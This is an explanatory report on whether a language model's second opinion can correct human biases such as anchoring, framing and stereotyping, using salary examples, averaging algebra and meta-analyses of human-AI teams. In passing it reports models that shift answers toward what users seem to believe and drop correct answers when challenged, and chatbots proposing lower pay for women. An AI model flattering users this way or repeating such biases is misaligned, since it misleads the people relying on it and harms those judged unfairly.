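# Can advice from a language model correct human bias when people and models make the same errors?

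## Why would a second opinion from a model correct a person's bias?

People make predictable errors of judgement, and a common remedy is to ask someone else. They now often ask a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that learns from an enormous body of human writing. Pay is a typical subject. In *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026), OpenAI counted nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings from ChatGPT users in the United States. A second opinion corrects an error only if the two opinions go wrong in different ways, which can't be taken for granted because models learn from people.

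Suppose a manager has to set a new hire's salary. Comparable firms pay about $80,000. The manager doesn't know this, but has seen the company's first offer of $60,000, and would settle on $70,000 without advice. The manager asks a chatbot what a fair salary would be.

The low offer may have no effect on the chatbot, which then gives the right answer, $80,000. It may lower the chatbot's answer to $70,000, the same as the manager's. Or it may raise the answer to $90,000, as happens when somebody overcorrects for an offer that looks stingy. If the manager averages the chatbot's answer with their own, the salary comes out at $75,000, $70,000 or $80,000, respectively. Only the last is right, because the chatbot's $10,000 error cancels the manager's. When the chatbot is right, averaging in the manager's estimate makes the salary $5,000 too low.

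Some terms make this easier to talk about. *Bias* is the part of error that keeps the same direction across repeated judgements of one kind: the manager comes out low on hire after hire, by $10,000 on average. *Noise* is the part that scatters around the bias, so that the manager is $12,000 low on Monday and $8,000 low on Friday. A *shared bias* is one that the person and the model hold in the same direction, as with the chatbot that also answered $70,000. *Complementarity* means that a person and a model deciding together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. In the example, splitting the difference achieves complementarity only with the chatbot that errs upward. (Over many hires, two judges with no bias at all can achieve it too, because part of their noise cancels.)

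Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, found all three results when testing nine models for this effect in 2,430 combinations of model, wording and question. They ranged from answers moving away from the number, through no effect, to a stronger pull toward it than people usually show. Vaccaro meant this as a warning about how easily a researcher can pick a result, not as an estimate of what models typically do.

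In the closest test of the manager's situation, *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) asked two smaller commercial models to price a T-shirt. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended about $64 on average. That average fell by about $8 when the prompt added that the consulting firm McKinsey had suggested $52, and by less than $3 when the prompt attributed the same suggestion to an intern. Cohen and Hage-Youssef worry that managers will mistake such an answer for an independent second opinion, when their own question has already shaped it.

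### The biases in question

The manager's estimate shows *anchoring*, in which a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one, pulls an estimate toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

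A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused only by wording. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that threatened 600 people and offered a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. Of the people asked, 72% chose the certain option. When both options were worded in terms of deaths, so that the certain one became "400 people will die", only 22% chose it.

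*Stereotyping* is judging a person by beliefs about their group. In 2012 Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues sent 127 science professors the same application for a laboratory manager job, with a man's name on some copies and a woman's on the others. The professors proposed a starting salary of about $30,200 for the man and $26,500 for the woman.

There is some evidence that chatbots show biases similar to those in the last two experiments, and the evidence on pay is rather direct. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) had chatbots suggest an opening figure for salary negotiations to users with different personas, and they suggested lower figures for women than for men, according to FlowingData's *salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025). If a woman brings a chatbot's figure to the manager in the example, and the manager checks it against another chatbot, both could be repeating what the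 professors did.

### Many judges, and the condition on them

A second opinion can help because the combined judgment of a group can be more accurate than most of its members' individual judgments. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox from a livestock fair in Plymouth. Individual guesses were often far off, but the median was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. More than a century earlier, the Marquis de Condorcet had proved something similar for votes. If each juror is right 60% of the time and errs independently, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 98% of the time. James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) gave the idea its popular name and listed independence among the conditions for it to work.

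Independence is a strong condition. It requires that knowing one judge is mistaken on a case doesn't help predict whether another judge will be mistaken on it. If 100 of Condorcet's jurors copy the remaining one, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than that juror alone. Jurors can also make the same mistakes without talking to each other, if they all read the same misleading newspaper.

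Galton's crowd also needed members who did not all lean the same way. Two judges can share a bias without having correlated errors, and the reverse is also possible. *Error correlation* measures how far two judges' errors rise and fall together from case to case, on a scale from -1 to 1. Suppose the manager and the chatbot both set salaries $10,000 too low on average, but make their worst misses on quite different jobs. They share a bias, but their errors do not rise and fall together. Now suppose both are right on average, but both overshoot on sales jobs and undershoot on nursing jobs. Neither is biased overall, but the second opinion is of little use because it misses wherever the first one does. Averaging does not reduce a shared bias, however many judges there are, and the higher the error correlation, the less noise averaging removes.

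Tversky and Kahneman observed in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people are more confident but predict less accurately when their sources repeat one another than when the sources are independent. Treating a second opinion as independent when it rests partly on the same evidence or errors is called *correlation neglect*. A manager who privately thinks of $70,000 and then hears $70,000 from a chatbot could easily make this mistake.

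### Why a model's errors may not be independent

A language model learns in two main stages. In the first, a company adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, most of it written by people. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict, including regular mistakes. If people who write about pay tend to quote lower figures for women, a model that predicts their writing well will do the same. The model might still have less random error than one person, because the quirks of any single writer largely cancel out over billions of pages. But mistakes that most writers make in the same direction do not cancel out.

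In the second stage of training, people rate the model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so an answer that repeats a misconception they hold will tend to score better than one that contradicts it. The ratings may therefore fail to remove a shared bias, or may strengthen it. Cohen and Hage-Youssef cite several studies in which models trained this way moved their answers toward what the user seemed to believe and gave up correct answers when challenged. Developers can use automatic checks instead of human opinion to train models on mathematics or code, but no such check exists for questions like what salary is fair.

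The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that people and models err differently. They describe human errors as clustered at the edges of what a person knows and usually accompanied by some awareness of ignorance, whereas a model's errors appear at seemingly random points and with full confidence. If so, a person and a model could catch each other's mistakes. But Schneier and Sanders allow for exceptions, including that models react to a question's phrasing much as poll respondents do, which is close to a framing effect. Their essay also contains no measurements. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) measured human and model errors and found them positively correlated, strongly on forecasting questions and more modestly on a set of survey experiments. The value of a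 second opinion to the manager therefore depends on whether the model tends to make the same error as people on that kind of question.

### What happens when people and AI decide together

If second opinions from machines worked as hoped, people with AI advice would regularly outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected experiments that can test this. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons.

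Hedges' g puts scan reading and hotel reviews on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Combinations of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). Similarly, a manager who splits the difference with a chatbot that was right does better than with no advice, but worse than if they had accepted the chatbot's answer.

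The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with two tasks from a single earlier study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. They guess that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

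The kind of task also mattered. Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options showed losses (g = -0.27), while tasks such as writing or making images showed an apparent gain (g = 0.19). That gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference.

The experiments differed greatly from one another, so -0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular use. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, which would inflate the 0.64 estimate, but they found no such signs for the -0.23 estimate. Most of the systems were not language models.

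That last gap has since been partly filled. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and code 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = -0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. They checked samples of 30 papers at each step and had a model from a different family audit more. They concede that models from different families may still make similar errors, which is the manager's problem again, now between two models.

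### Shared error is one explanation among several

The negative numbers don't prove that people and machines make the same mistakes, because the meta-analyses use average scores, which don't show whether the person and the AI were wrong on the same cases. Over-reliance, where people accept wrong advice, and under-reliance, where they reject correct advice, could also explain the numbers without any shared errors. A human made the final decision in nearly all of the experiments in the 2024 collection, so people had many opportunities to do both. The hotel reviews look like a case of under-reliance, because people who were barely better than chance overruled the more accurate AI often enough to lose four points.

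Another possible explanation is that participants never had a chance to learn whom to trust. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the same 74 papers and finds that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The estimate was positive when participants got both an explanation from the AI and the right answer (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero), but clearly negative when they got only the explanation (g = -0.31). None of the experiments varied this feedback on purpose, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

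Berger and colleagues also note that gains are well documented when a statistical procedure combines independent human and AI judgements. In those cases, the person and the model cannot have been making all the same errors, and losses in similar tasks probably come from how people use the advice. But this evidence is about judgements made separately. When the manager types the $60,000 offer into the chatbot's prompt, the two judgements are no longer separate.

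## How much does averaging help when two judges share errors?

If the manager settles on a figure before opening the chatbot, the two judgements stay separate. A little algebra then gives the gain from averaging them, which depends on each judge's bias, the spread of each judge's noise, and the correlation between their errors.

Call the person H and the model M. Each judge's error on a case is a constant part plus a part that varies from case to case:

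H's error = bH + nH

M's error = bM + nM

Here b is the bias and n is the noise, which averages to zero over many cases. The average of the two estimates has an error of (bH + bM)/2 + (nH + nM)/2.

Researchers usually score estimates by *squared error*. They multiply each miss by itself and take the mean over many cases, so one miss of $20,000 counts as much as four misses of $10,000. Squaring the error of the average gives the square of the bias part, the square of the noise part, and a cross term that comes to zero over many cases because the noise does. With s for the spread of a judge's noise (its standard deviation) and r for the error correlation, the result is:

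squared error of the average = ((bH + bM)/2)² + (sH² + sM² + 2·r·sH·sM)/4

The bias term and the noise term limit the gain from averaging separately. If the two judges have equal spreads and r = -1, averaging cancels their noise completely but leaves a shared bias unchanged. If their biases cancel, the noise term remains, and averaging removes none of it when the spreads are equal and r = 1.

A constant bias shared by people and a model does not affect their error correlation r, because a correlation measures how errors vary around their own means. So a low r is not enough to make the model a good second opinion.

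Whether a shared error counts as bias or correlation also depends on which judgements are grouped together. Suppose both judges come out $10,000 too high on sales jobs and $10,000 too low on nursing jobs, with independent noise of spread $10,000. Analysing the two types of job separately gives a shared bias in each and r = 0, while pooling them in equal numbers gives no bias and r = 0.5. The formula gives the same squared error either way, 150 when errors are measured in thousands of dollars.

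### Three models for one manager

Suppose this manager is worse than the one in the earlier example, with estimates that are $20,000 too low on average. If we measure errors in thousands of dollars, both judges have a spread of 10, and r is 0, the manager alone has a squared error of 20² + 10² = 500. The table shows the results for three different models.

| Model's bias | Squared error of the model alone | Squared error of the average |
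|---|---|---|
| -20, the same as the manager's | 500 | 450 |
| 0 | 100 | 150 |
| +20 | 500 | 50 |

Averaging with the model that shares the manager's bias removes half of the noise (50 out of 100) and none of the bias. The remaining squared error of 450 corresponds to a typical miss of about $21,000, compared with $22,000 without advice. Averaging in a thousand more models of the same kind would only reduce the squared error to 400.

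Averaging with the unbiased model cuts the manager's squared error from 500 to 150. But the model's own squared error is 100, so the average is worse than the model alone. This is a reason to replace the manager's judgement rather than combine the two. A weighted average that gives the manager a weight of one sixth does slightly better than the model alone, at about 83, but someone would have to know to use that weight instead of one half.

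The model that errs upward is as inaccurate as the manager, but the average of their estimates is more accurate than even the unbiased model alone, which is a reason to combine them. However, improving the model can make the average less accurate. If a developer removes the model's bias, the model's own squared error falls from 500 to 100, but the squared error of the average rises from 50 to 150.

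The model's bias doesn't have to match the manager's exactly. With these spreads, averaging beats the better of the two whenever the model's bias is between about +4 and +62. At +60 the model alone has a squared error of 3,700, and averaging it in still lowers the manager's from 500 to 450. If the model's bias is anywhere between about -17 and +4, averaging is worse than simply using the model. (Just below -17 there is a narrow band in which averaging wins slightly, because the two judges are then about equally bad and some of their noise cancels.)

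All of this assumes that nobody knows the biases. If the company had good records showing that the manager's estimates average $20,000 too low, it could add $20,000 to each one. The manager's squared error would drop to 100, and averaging the corrected estimates with the unbiased model's would give a squared error of 50. An adviser with the opposite bias is useful mainly when nobody can measure and subtract the manager's bias.

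### How many judges are correlated judges worth?

For judges with no bias, there is a neat way to express what correlation costs. Suppose n judges all have spread s, and every pair has error correlation r. Their average has a squared error of s²·(1 + (n-1)·r)/n, while the average of m independent judges has s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the n correlated ones are worth:

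m = n/(1 + (n-1)·r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this equivalence. At r = 0.5, two judges are worth 1.33 independent ones and ten are worth 1.82. Adding more judges never raises m above 1/r, which is 2 here. At r = 0.8, no number of judges is worth more than 1.25 independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called the result surprising and gave a geometric intuition for why an extra correlated expert usually adds so little.

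Values of r this high occur among people. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Around 40 participants now predict American growth and inflation for it every quarter. Between 1968 and 2023, the correlation between forecasters' errors was 0.80 to 0.84 for growth, depending on how far ahead they predicted, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. By the ceiling above, any number of these forecasters is worth at most about 1.2 independent ones for growth and about 1.5 to 1.7 for inflation.

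Averaging five forecasters cut the squared error by 13% to 16% for growth and by 28% to 34% for inflation, compared with a single typical forecaster. Averaging fifteen instead of five cut it by another two or three percentage points for growth and about five for inflation. Diebold and colleagues multiply the raw errors together without subtracting each forecaster's mean error, so any bias that the economists share would count as correlation. Their r is therefore slightly broader than the r in the formula for H and M.

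Their algebra also shows that adding a second judge brings half of the improvement that an unlimited number of equally good judges would bring, whatever the correlation r between their errors. At r = 0.8, a second judge cuts the squared error by 10%, and an unlimited number would cut it by 20%. A tenth or eleventh judge hardly reduces it further. So a manager who has asked one chatbot has little to gain from asking five more unless they make different errors.

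Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list correlations between experts from earlier studies: 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Agreement is not a problem when it comes from experts being right, but in the paper's model accuracy explains little of such high agreement. Agreement depends most on how much the pieces of evidence repeat one another, and much less on differences in how experts weigh the evidence.

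In a test of the model, 16 fantasy-baseball enthusiasts estimated the value of unnamed players from a few statistics. The judges' estimates correlated at 0.88 in the group that saw four statistics that largely duplicated each other, and at 0.77 in a group that saw four less repetitive ones. These numbers are rough because each group had only four or five people, but their order matched the model's prediction.

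Broomell and Budescu describe Robin Hogarth's 1978 result that adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can help more than adding the expert with the best individual record. Someone who already has one good adviser may therefore do better by adding a slightly worse one who works from different evidence.

### The average judge and the better judge

Claims that averaging "always helps" are usually correct, but they compare the average with a different standard from complementarity.

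Larrick and Soll, in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), say that two estimates *bracket* the truth when they fall on opposite sides of it. Suppose the right salary is $80,000. If the manager's estimate is $70,000 and the chatbot's is $76,000, both are too low. They miss by $10,000 and $4,000, and their average misses by $7,000, the mean of the two misses. If the chatbot's estimate is $82,000 instead, the estimates bracket the truth. The misses are now $10,000 and $2,000, with a mean of $6,000, but the average of the estimates is $76,000, which misses by only $4,000.

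So if two judges ever bracket the truth, averaging must be more accurate than the average judge over all the cases combined, because it never does worse when they don't bracket it. In experiments, Larrick and Soll found that many people instead assume the average of two opinions is only as accurate as a typical one of them, which would make it sensible to pick one adviser and stick with them.

Bias also affects bracketing more than the mere presence of a second judge does. If the noise in the three-model example follows a bell curve, the manager and the model with the same bias bracket the truth in about 4% of cases, compared with 50% for the unbiased model and 96% for the oppositely biased one. Correlated errors also make bracketing less likely. Two unbiased judges bracket the truth in 50% of cases at r = 0, a third at r = 0.5 and about 20% at r = 0.8.

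The social scientist Scott Page popularised a more general statement under the name *diversity prediction theorem*. For any group of estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals - diversity

where diversity is the mean squared distance of the estimates from their own average. In the example from the start of the report, the manager says $70,000. A chatbot that says $90,000 gives an average individual error of 100 (in thousands, squared) and a diversity of 100, so the average has no error. A chatbot that also says $70,000 gives 100 and 0, so the average keeps all of it. With a chatbot that is right, the figures are 50 and 25, which leaves 25, the square of the $5,000 miss.

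This is an identity, so it holds for every group on every question and doesn't require independence. But more diversity doesn't always make the average more accurate, because a judge can add diversity by being very wrong. If the chatbot in the last case said $110,000 instead of $80,000, diversity would rise from 25 to 400, but the average individual error would rise from 50 to 500, and the average of the two estimates would be off by $10,000 instead of $5,000.

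The theorem also compares the group only with its average member. In the bracketing example, the averaged estimate missed by $4,000, which was better than the judges' average miss of $6,000, but the chatbot alone missed by $2,000. A manager who can tell which judge is better should use that judge's estimate instead of the average.

For two judges with no bias, the noise term determines exactly when a plain average beats the better judge. At r = 0, it does so as long as the weaker judge's spread is less than 1.73 times the better judge's. This limit falls to 1.30 times at r = 0.5 and 1.11 times at r = 0.8, and at r = 1 the average never beats the better judge. People and models often differ in skill by more than these limits, so a plain average can easily fall short of complementarity even when neither is biased.

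### Weights other than half and half

If the judges differ in skill, an obvious fix is to give the better one more weight. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, names J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, whose paper came out in 1969, among the first to develop a general way of combining forecasts optimally. For two unbiased judges, their rule gives H this share of the total weight, and M the rest:

weight on H = (sM² - r·sH·sM)/(sH² + sM² - 2·r·sH·sM)

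If the person's errors have a spread of 10 and the model's have a spread of 5, the model alone has a squared error of 25.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the person | Squared error with the best weights | Squared error of the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20 | 31 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 23 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25 | 44 |
| 0.8 | -33% | 20 | 51 |

The plain average is worse than the model alone in every row. With the best weights, including the person's judgment helps at r = 0, helps less at r = 0.25, and doesn't help at r = 0.5.

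The person's estimate gets zero weight when their spread is twice the model's and r is 0.5, because their errors then behave as if they had copied the model's estimate and added random mistakes. Their estimate therefore adds no information to the model's. In general, the weaker judge's weight reaches zero when r equals the better judge's spread divided by the weaker judge's. Above that point the best weight is negative, which means moving the model's estimate *away* from the person's. If the person estimates $70,000 and the model estimates $79,000, the rule in the last row gives $82,000.

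Very few managers would do this, and it would be unwise without a lot of data. The formula needs both spreads and the correlation, which have to be estimated from past cases where the right answer later became known. With a short record the estimates are poor, and an error in r can give a useful opinion a negative weight. Diebold and colleagues point out that plain averages have performed very well in forecasting since the 1980s, even though they aren't optimal in general. They are optimal when all the judges have equal spreads and every pair has the same correlation, which may be roughly true of professional economists but is less plausible for a person and a machine.

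Changing the weights also can't remove a bias that both judges hold to the same degree, because any weighted average of their answers has that same bias.

### Crowds with a common bias

Sports betting offers a test of what happens when a human crowd shares errors. A bookmaker's *point spread* is a handicap. If the New England Patriots are favoured by 6.5 points, a bet on them wins only if they win by more than that. Bookmakers aim for spreads that give each side an even chance, so knowing which team is stronger isn't enough to win the bet.

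In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had fans wager over $20,000 on professional American football games over a season, with point spreads that put the favourites at a disadvantage. The crowd still picked favourites more often than underdogs, even when the bettors knew the spreads disadvantaged favourites. The bias grew as the season went on. Simmons and colleagues suggest that fans took credit for their wins and explained away their losses, which reinforced their reliance on intuition.

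In the Data Colada blog post *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Joseph Simmons attributes the bias to people's first impression, which is about who will win the game and ignores the spread. People rarely talk themselves out of that impression. Simmons entered a contest against colleagues at the Wharton business school, all of whom picked significantly more favourites than underdogs. He used a statistical model for all 239 of his predictions and won.

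Simmons and colleagues also found that when fans estimated the difference in points between the teams, instead of choosing a side of the spread, their predictions were unbiased and more accurate. So the bias came at least partly from the form of the question, and asking more fans the same question would not have fixed it.

Unlike averaging, voting can make a shared bias worse. If each of 101 fans has a 40% chance of picking the right side, the majority picks it about 2% of the time. This is the reverse of Condorcet's theorem, where the same calculation gave 98% for jurors who are each right 60% of the time.

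Correlated votes weaken Condorcet's jury theorem even when jurors are right more often than not. Ladha (1991) took up this problem in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, and later results are more modest than Condorcet's. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) note that real voters notoriously violate the theorem's independence assumption, and they prove that under more defensible assumptions large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

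Even a small correlation between jurors can remove much of the benefit of a large jury. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 80% of cases, where each juror is right 70% of the time, and is misleading in the other 20%, where each juror is right only 20% of the time. Overall, each juror is right 60% of the time, like Condorcet's jurors. But a majority of 101 gets nearly all of the ordinary cases right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it is right 80% of the time, compared with 98% if the jurors were independent. The correlation between any two jurors' votes is only about 0.17, yet a bigger jury would do no better.

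With more correlation, the majority can be worse than a single juror. If every juror is right on half of the cases and has a 20% chance of being right on each of the others, a single juror is right 60% of the time, but the majority of a large jury is right only about 50% of the time. The correlation between two jurors' votes is 0.67, which is lower than the error correlation among the growth forecasters.

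Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitable voting rule still converges on the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. The jurors in both examples don't meet this condition, because the same evidence misleads every new juror. A person and a single model can't form a majority when they disagree, so on questions with fixed options they need another rule, such as going with whichever is more confident.

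## When can a person and a model beat the better of the two?

Following whichever judge is more confident can be more accurate than relying on either one alone, though often only slightly. Suppose the manager now faces the yes-or-no question of whether this candidate would turn down $60,000. The manager and the chatbot are each right on 80% of such questions, and yes and no are equally common. If they only say yes or no, then when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The second opinion therefore leaves accuracy at 80%, no matter how much their errors overlap. Accuracy can improve only if the manager also considers how confident each of them is.

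### Adding up two signals

A common way to model confidence is to give each judge a *signal*, a number that summarises the judge's evidence on a case. A positive signal means yes, a negative one means no, and a signal further from zero means more confidence. If the signals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a judge whose signal averages +0.84 when the right answer is yes, and -0.84 when it is no, is right 80% of the time. This judge's *signal strength* is 0.84. A strength of 0.52 gives 70% accuracy and 1.28 gives 90%.

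Suppose the manager's signal is -0.3 (62% sure the answer is no) and the chatbot's is +1.2 (88% sure the answer is yes). The signals add up to +0.9, so the pair answers yes. Adding the signals is the best possible rule for two equally strong judges, and it always gives the more confident judge's answer. The pair should be 82% sure of yes if the signals are independent, but only 73% sure if they have a correlation of 0.5.

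With dH and dM for the two strengths and r for the correlation between the signals (among cases with the same right answer), the best combination is as accurate as a single judge of strength D, where

D² = (dH² + dM² - 2·r·dH·dM)/(1 - r²)

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent formula in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. For two judges of equal strength d, it simplifies to D = d·√(2/(1 + r)). The table applies it to two judges who are each right 80% of the time.

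| Signal correlation | Correlation of right-or-wrong marks | How often they disagree | How often the more confident one is then right | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32% | 76% | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 23% | 65% | 83.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 10% | 56% | 80.6% |
| 0.96 | 0.80 | 6% | 54% | 80.2% |

Correlation reduces the gain because the judges disagree less often and, when they do disagree, the more confident one is less likely to be right. The gain is still above zero at every correlation below 1.

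The second column matters when reading published figures. A researcher who has only the judges' answers can mark each one right or wrong and correlate the marks. This correlation is lower than the one between the signals because the marks leave out how strong each signal was. The same two judges have a signal correlation of 0.5 and a mark correlation of 0.29, so combining two judges can bring a fairly small gain even when their mark correlation looks modest.

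The table also assumes that neither judge leans towards one answer. Suppose both signals shift by 0.5 towards no, because the manager and the chatbot both underestimate what candidates can earn elsewhere. Each is then right 77% of the time. If their signals are independent, adding them makes the pair right 83% of the time, compared with 88% without the shifts. If the chatbot's signal shifts by 0.5 towards yes instead, the biases cancel and the pair returns to 88%. As with estimates, neither shift changes the correlation.

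### When the weaker judge adds nothing

People and models are rarely equally good at a task. With unequal judges, the best rule gives the person's signal a weight proportional to dH - r·dM, which is zero when

r = dH/dM

This condition is the same as the one for estimates, because a judge with half the spread has twice the signal strength. The table shows the signal correlation at which the person adds nothing.

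| | Model right 80% | Model right 90% | Model right 95% | Model right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person right 70% | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Person right 80% | 1 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

So the better the model, the less correlated its signals must be with the person's for the person to help. A person who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time can together reach 84% if their signals are independent, and 82% at a correlation of 0.2. With a 90% model, the pair can reach about 92% and 90.5% in the same two cases, and at a correlation of 0.4 the person adds practically nothing. If a developer releases a better chatbot that makes mistakes in much the same pattern as the old one, the manager's own judgement may no longer help.

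Kong and colleagues explain the limit by treating evidence as a set of separate cues. They define *overlap* as the share of the model's cues that the person also has. Suppose each cue alone gives the right answer 64% of the time. A person with 2 cues is then right about 70% of the time, and a model with 12 cues about 90%. If they share no cues, the pair can reach 91.7%. If they share one, the best combination of their signals reaches 90.5%. If the model has both of the person's cues, the person has no evidence that the model lacks, and the pair is right 90% of the time, the same as the model alone. This is the limit, where the overlap is 2/12 and the signal correlation is 0.41.

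Shared errors, unlike shared cues, can push the correlation above the limit. If one misleading article affects the manager more than the chatbot, the manager's answer partly reveals how misleading the article was, and the best rule treats it as evidence against the option the manager chose, much as it can with estimates. At a signal correlation of 0.8, this rule could in principle use a person who is right 70% of the time to raise a model's accuracy from 90% to about 94%. In practice, though, the person adds nothing once the correlation reaches the limit.

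*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna et al., 2026), an earlier paper by the same six authors, reached similar conclusions about numerical estimates. A person who knows exactly how the model's information relates to their own is never worse off for seeing its answer. The answer is more useful when the model is more accurate, and less useful when their information overlaps more or the person is more skilled.

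They also give an example in which two weak opinions are much more informative together. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, two flags mean an 83% chance, which could justify treatment when one flag would not. The result depends heavily on whether the false alarms are independent. If half of the AI's false alarms are patients the doctor also flags, two flags mean only about a 9% chance.

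### Photographs, people and neural networks

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a similar model for questions with many options. Each judge has a score for every option. The right option scores higher on average, and the person's and the machine's scores for the same option are correlated. The machine outputs all of its scores, but the person only names one option and gives a confidence of low, medium or high, so the statistical model has to infer the person's scores. They fitted the statistical model to images with known labels, then used it to find the most probable label for new images.

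The experiment used 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, ovens and bicycles, each distorted at four levels of noise to give 4,800 images. A total of 145 people classified about 200 images each. Five image-recognition networks classified the same images after varying amounts of extra training on distorted pictures.

The underlying scores of a person and a network had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Some images were hard for nearly all people but easy for most networks, and others were the reverse. These differences are why a person and a network together could beat two people or two networks. In the yes-or-no version, two judges who are each 80% accurate reach 84% together at a correlation of 0.4 and 82% at 0.7.

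Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person paired with a machine beats both two people and two machines. This differs from beating the better of the two judges, and it matters to someone deciding whether to ask a colleague or a machine for a second opinion.

Their formula for the strength of a mixed pair, which is the one for D above, limits how far apart in accuracy the two judges can be if the pair is to beat two people or two networks. They illustrated this with correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks. If those numbers held for yes-or-no questions, a person who is right 80% of the time would do better with a 75% model than with another 80% person, but not with a model much worse than that. A 90% model would do better with an 83% person than with a second 90% model. The allowed gap shrinks as the correlation within the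 mixed pair rises, and there is a limit even when that correlation is zero.

The data were consistent with this. Across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs performed best only when the person and the network were fairly close in accuracy. Pairing a person with AlexNet, a low-accuracy network, did not always beat pairing two people.

Much of the gain again came from confidence. On the most distorted images, a mixed pair was right 63.6% of the time when the statistical model used only the chosen labels, and 74.8% when it also used both judges' confidence and corrected for the categories each tended to confuse. On the least distorted images, the figures were 89.5% and 93.3%.

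Image networks learn from labelled photographs, whereas a language model learns from people's writing, so its errors may be closer to theirs. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tried the approach with three sizes of Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. The task was to tell the real summary of a neuroscience study from a copy with altered results, and 171 neuroscientists provided 503 judgements. Each model chose the text that was less surprising given its predictions, and the difference in surprise served as its confidence. A simple regression then weighted each human or model judge's answer by the judge's confidence and reliability on other cases.

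The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert's judgement still improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to two conditions: both sides were more often right when they were more confident, and they found different questions difficult. But the researchers deliberately chose questions and models for which the gap in accuracy was small, because there is less to gain when one side is much more accurate. Models have improved a great deal since Llama 2, so according to the table of limits, an expert of the same skill would now need to make errors that differ more from the models' to contribute anything.

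### A proposed threshold

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to prove a sharp threshold for when two judges, who each answer yes or no with some confidence, can beat the better of the two. Under their theorem, some rule for combining the answers and confidence beats the better judge if the correlation between the judges' errors is below the threshold, and no rule does otherwise. For two equally accurate judges, the threshold is supposed to be about equal to their accuracy, so two judges who are each right 80% of the time could gain only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8.

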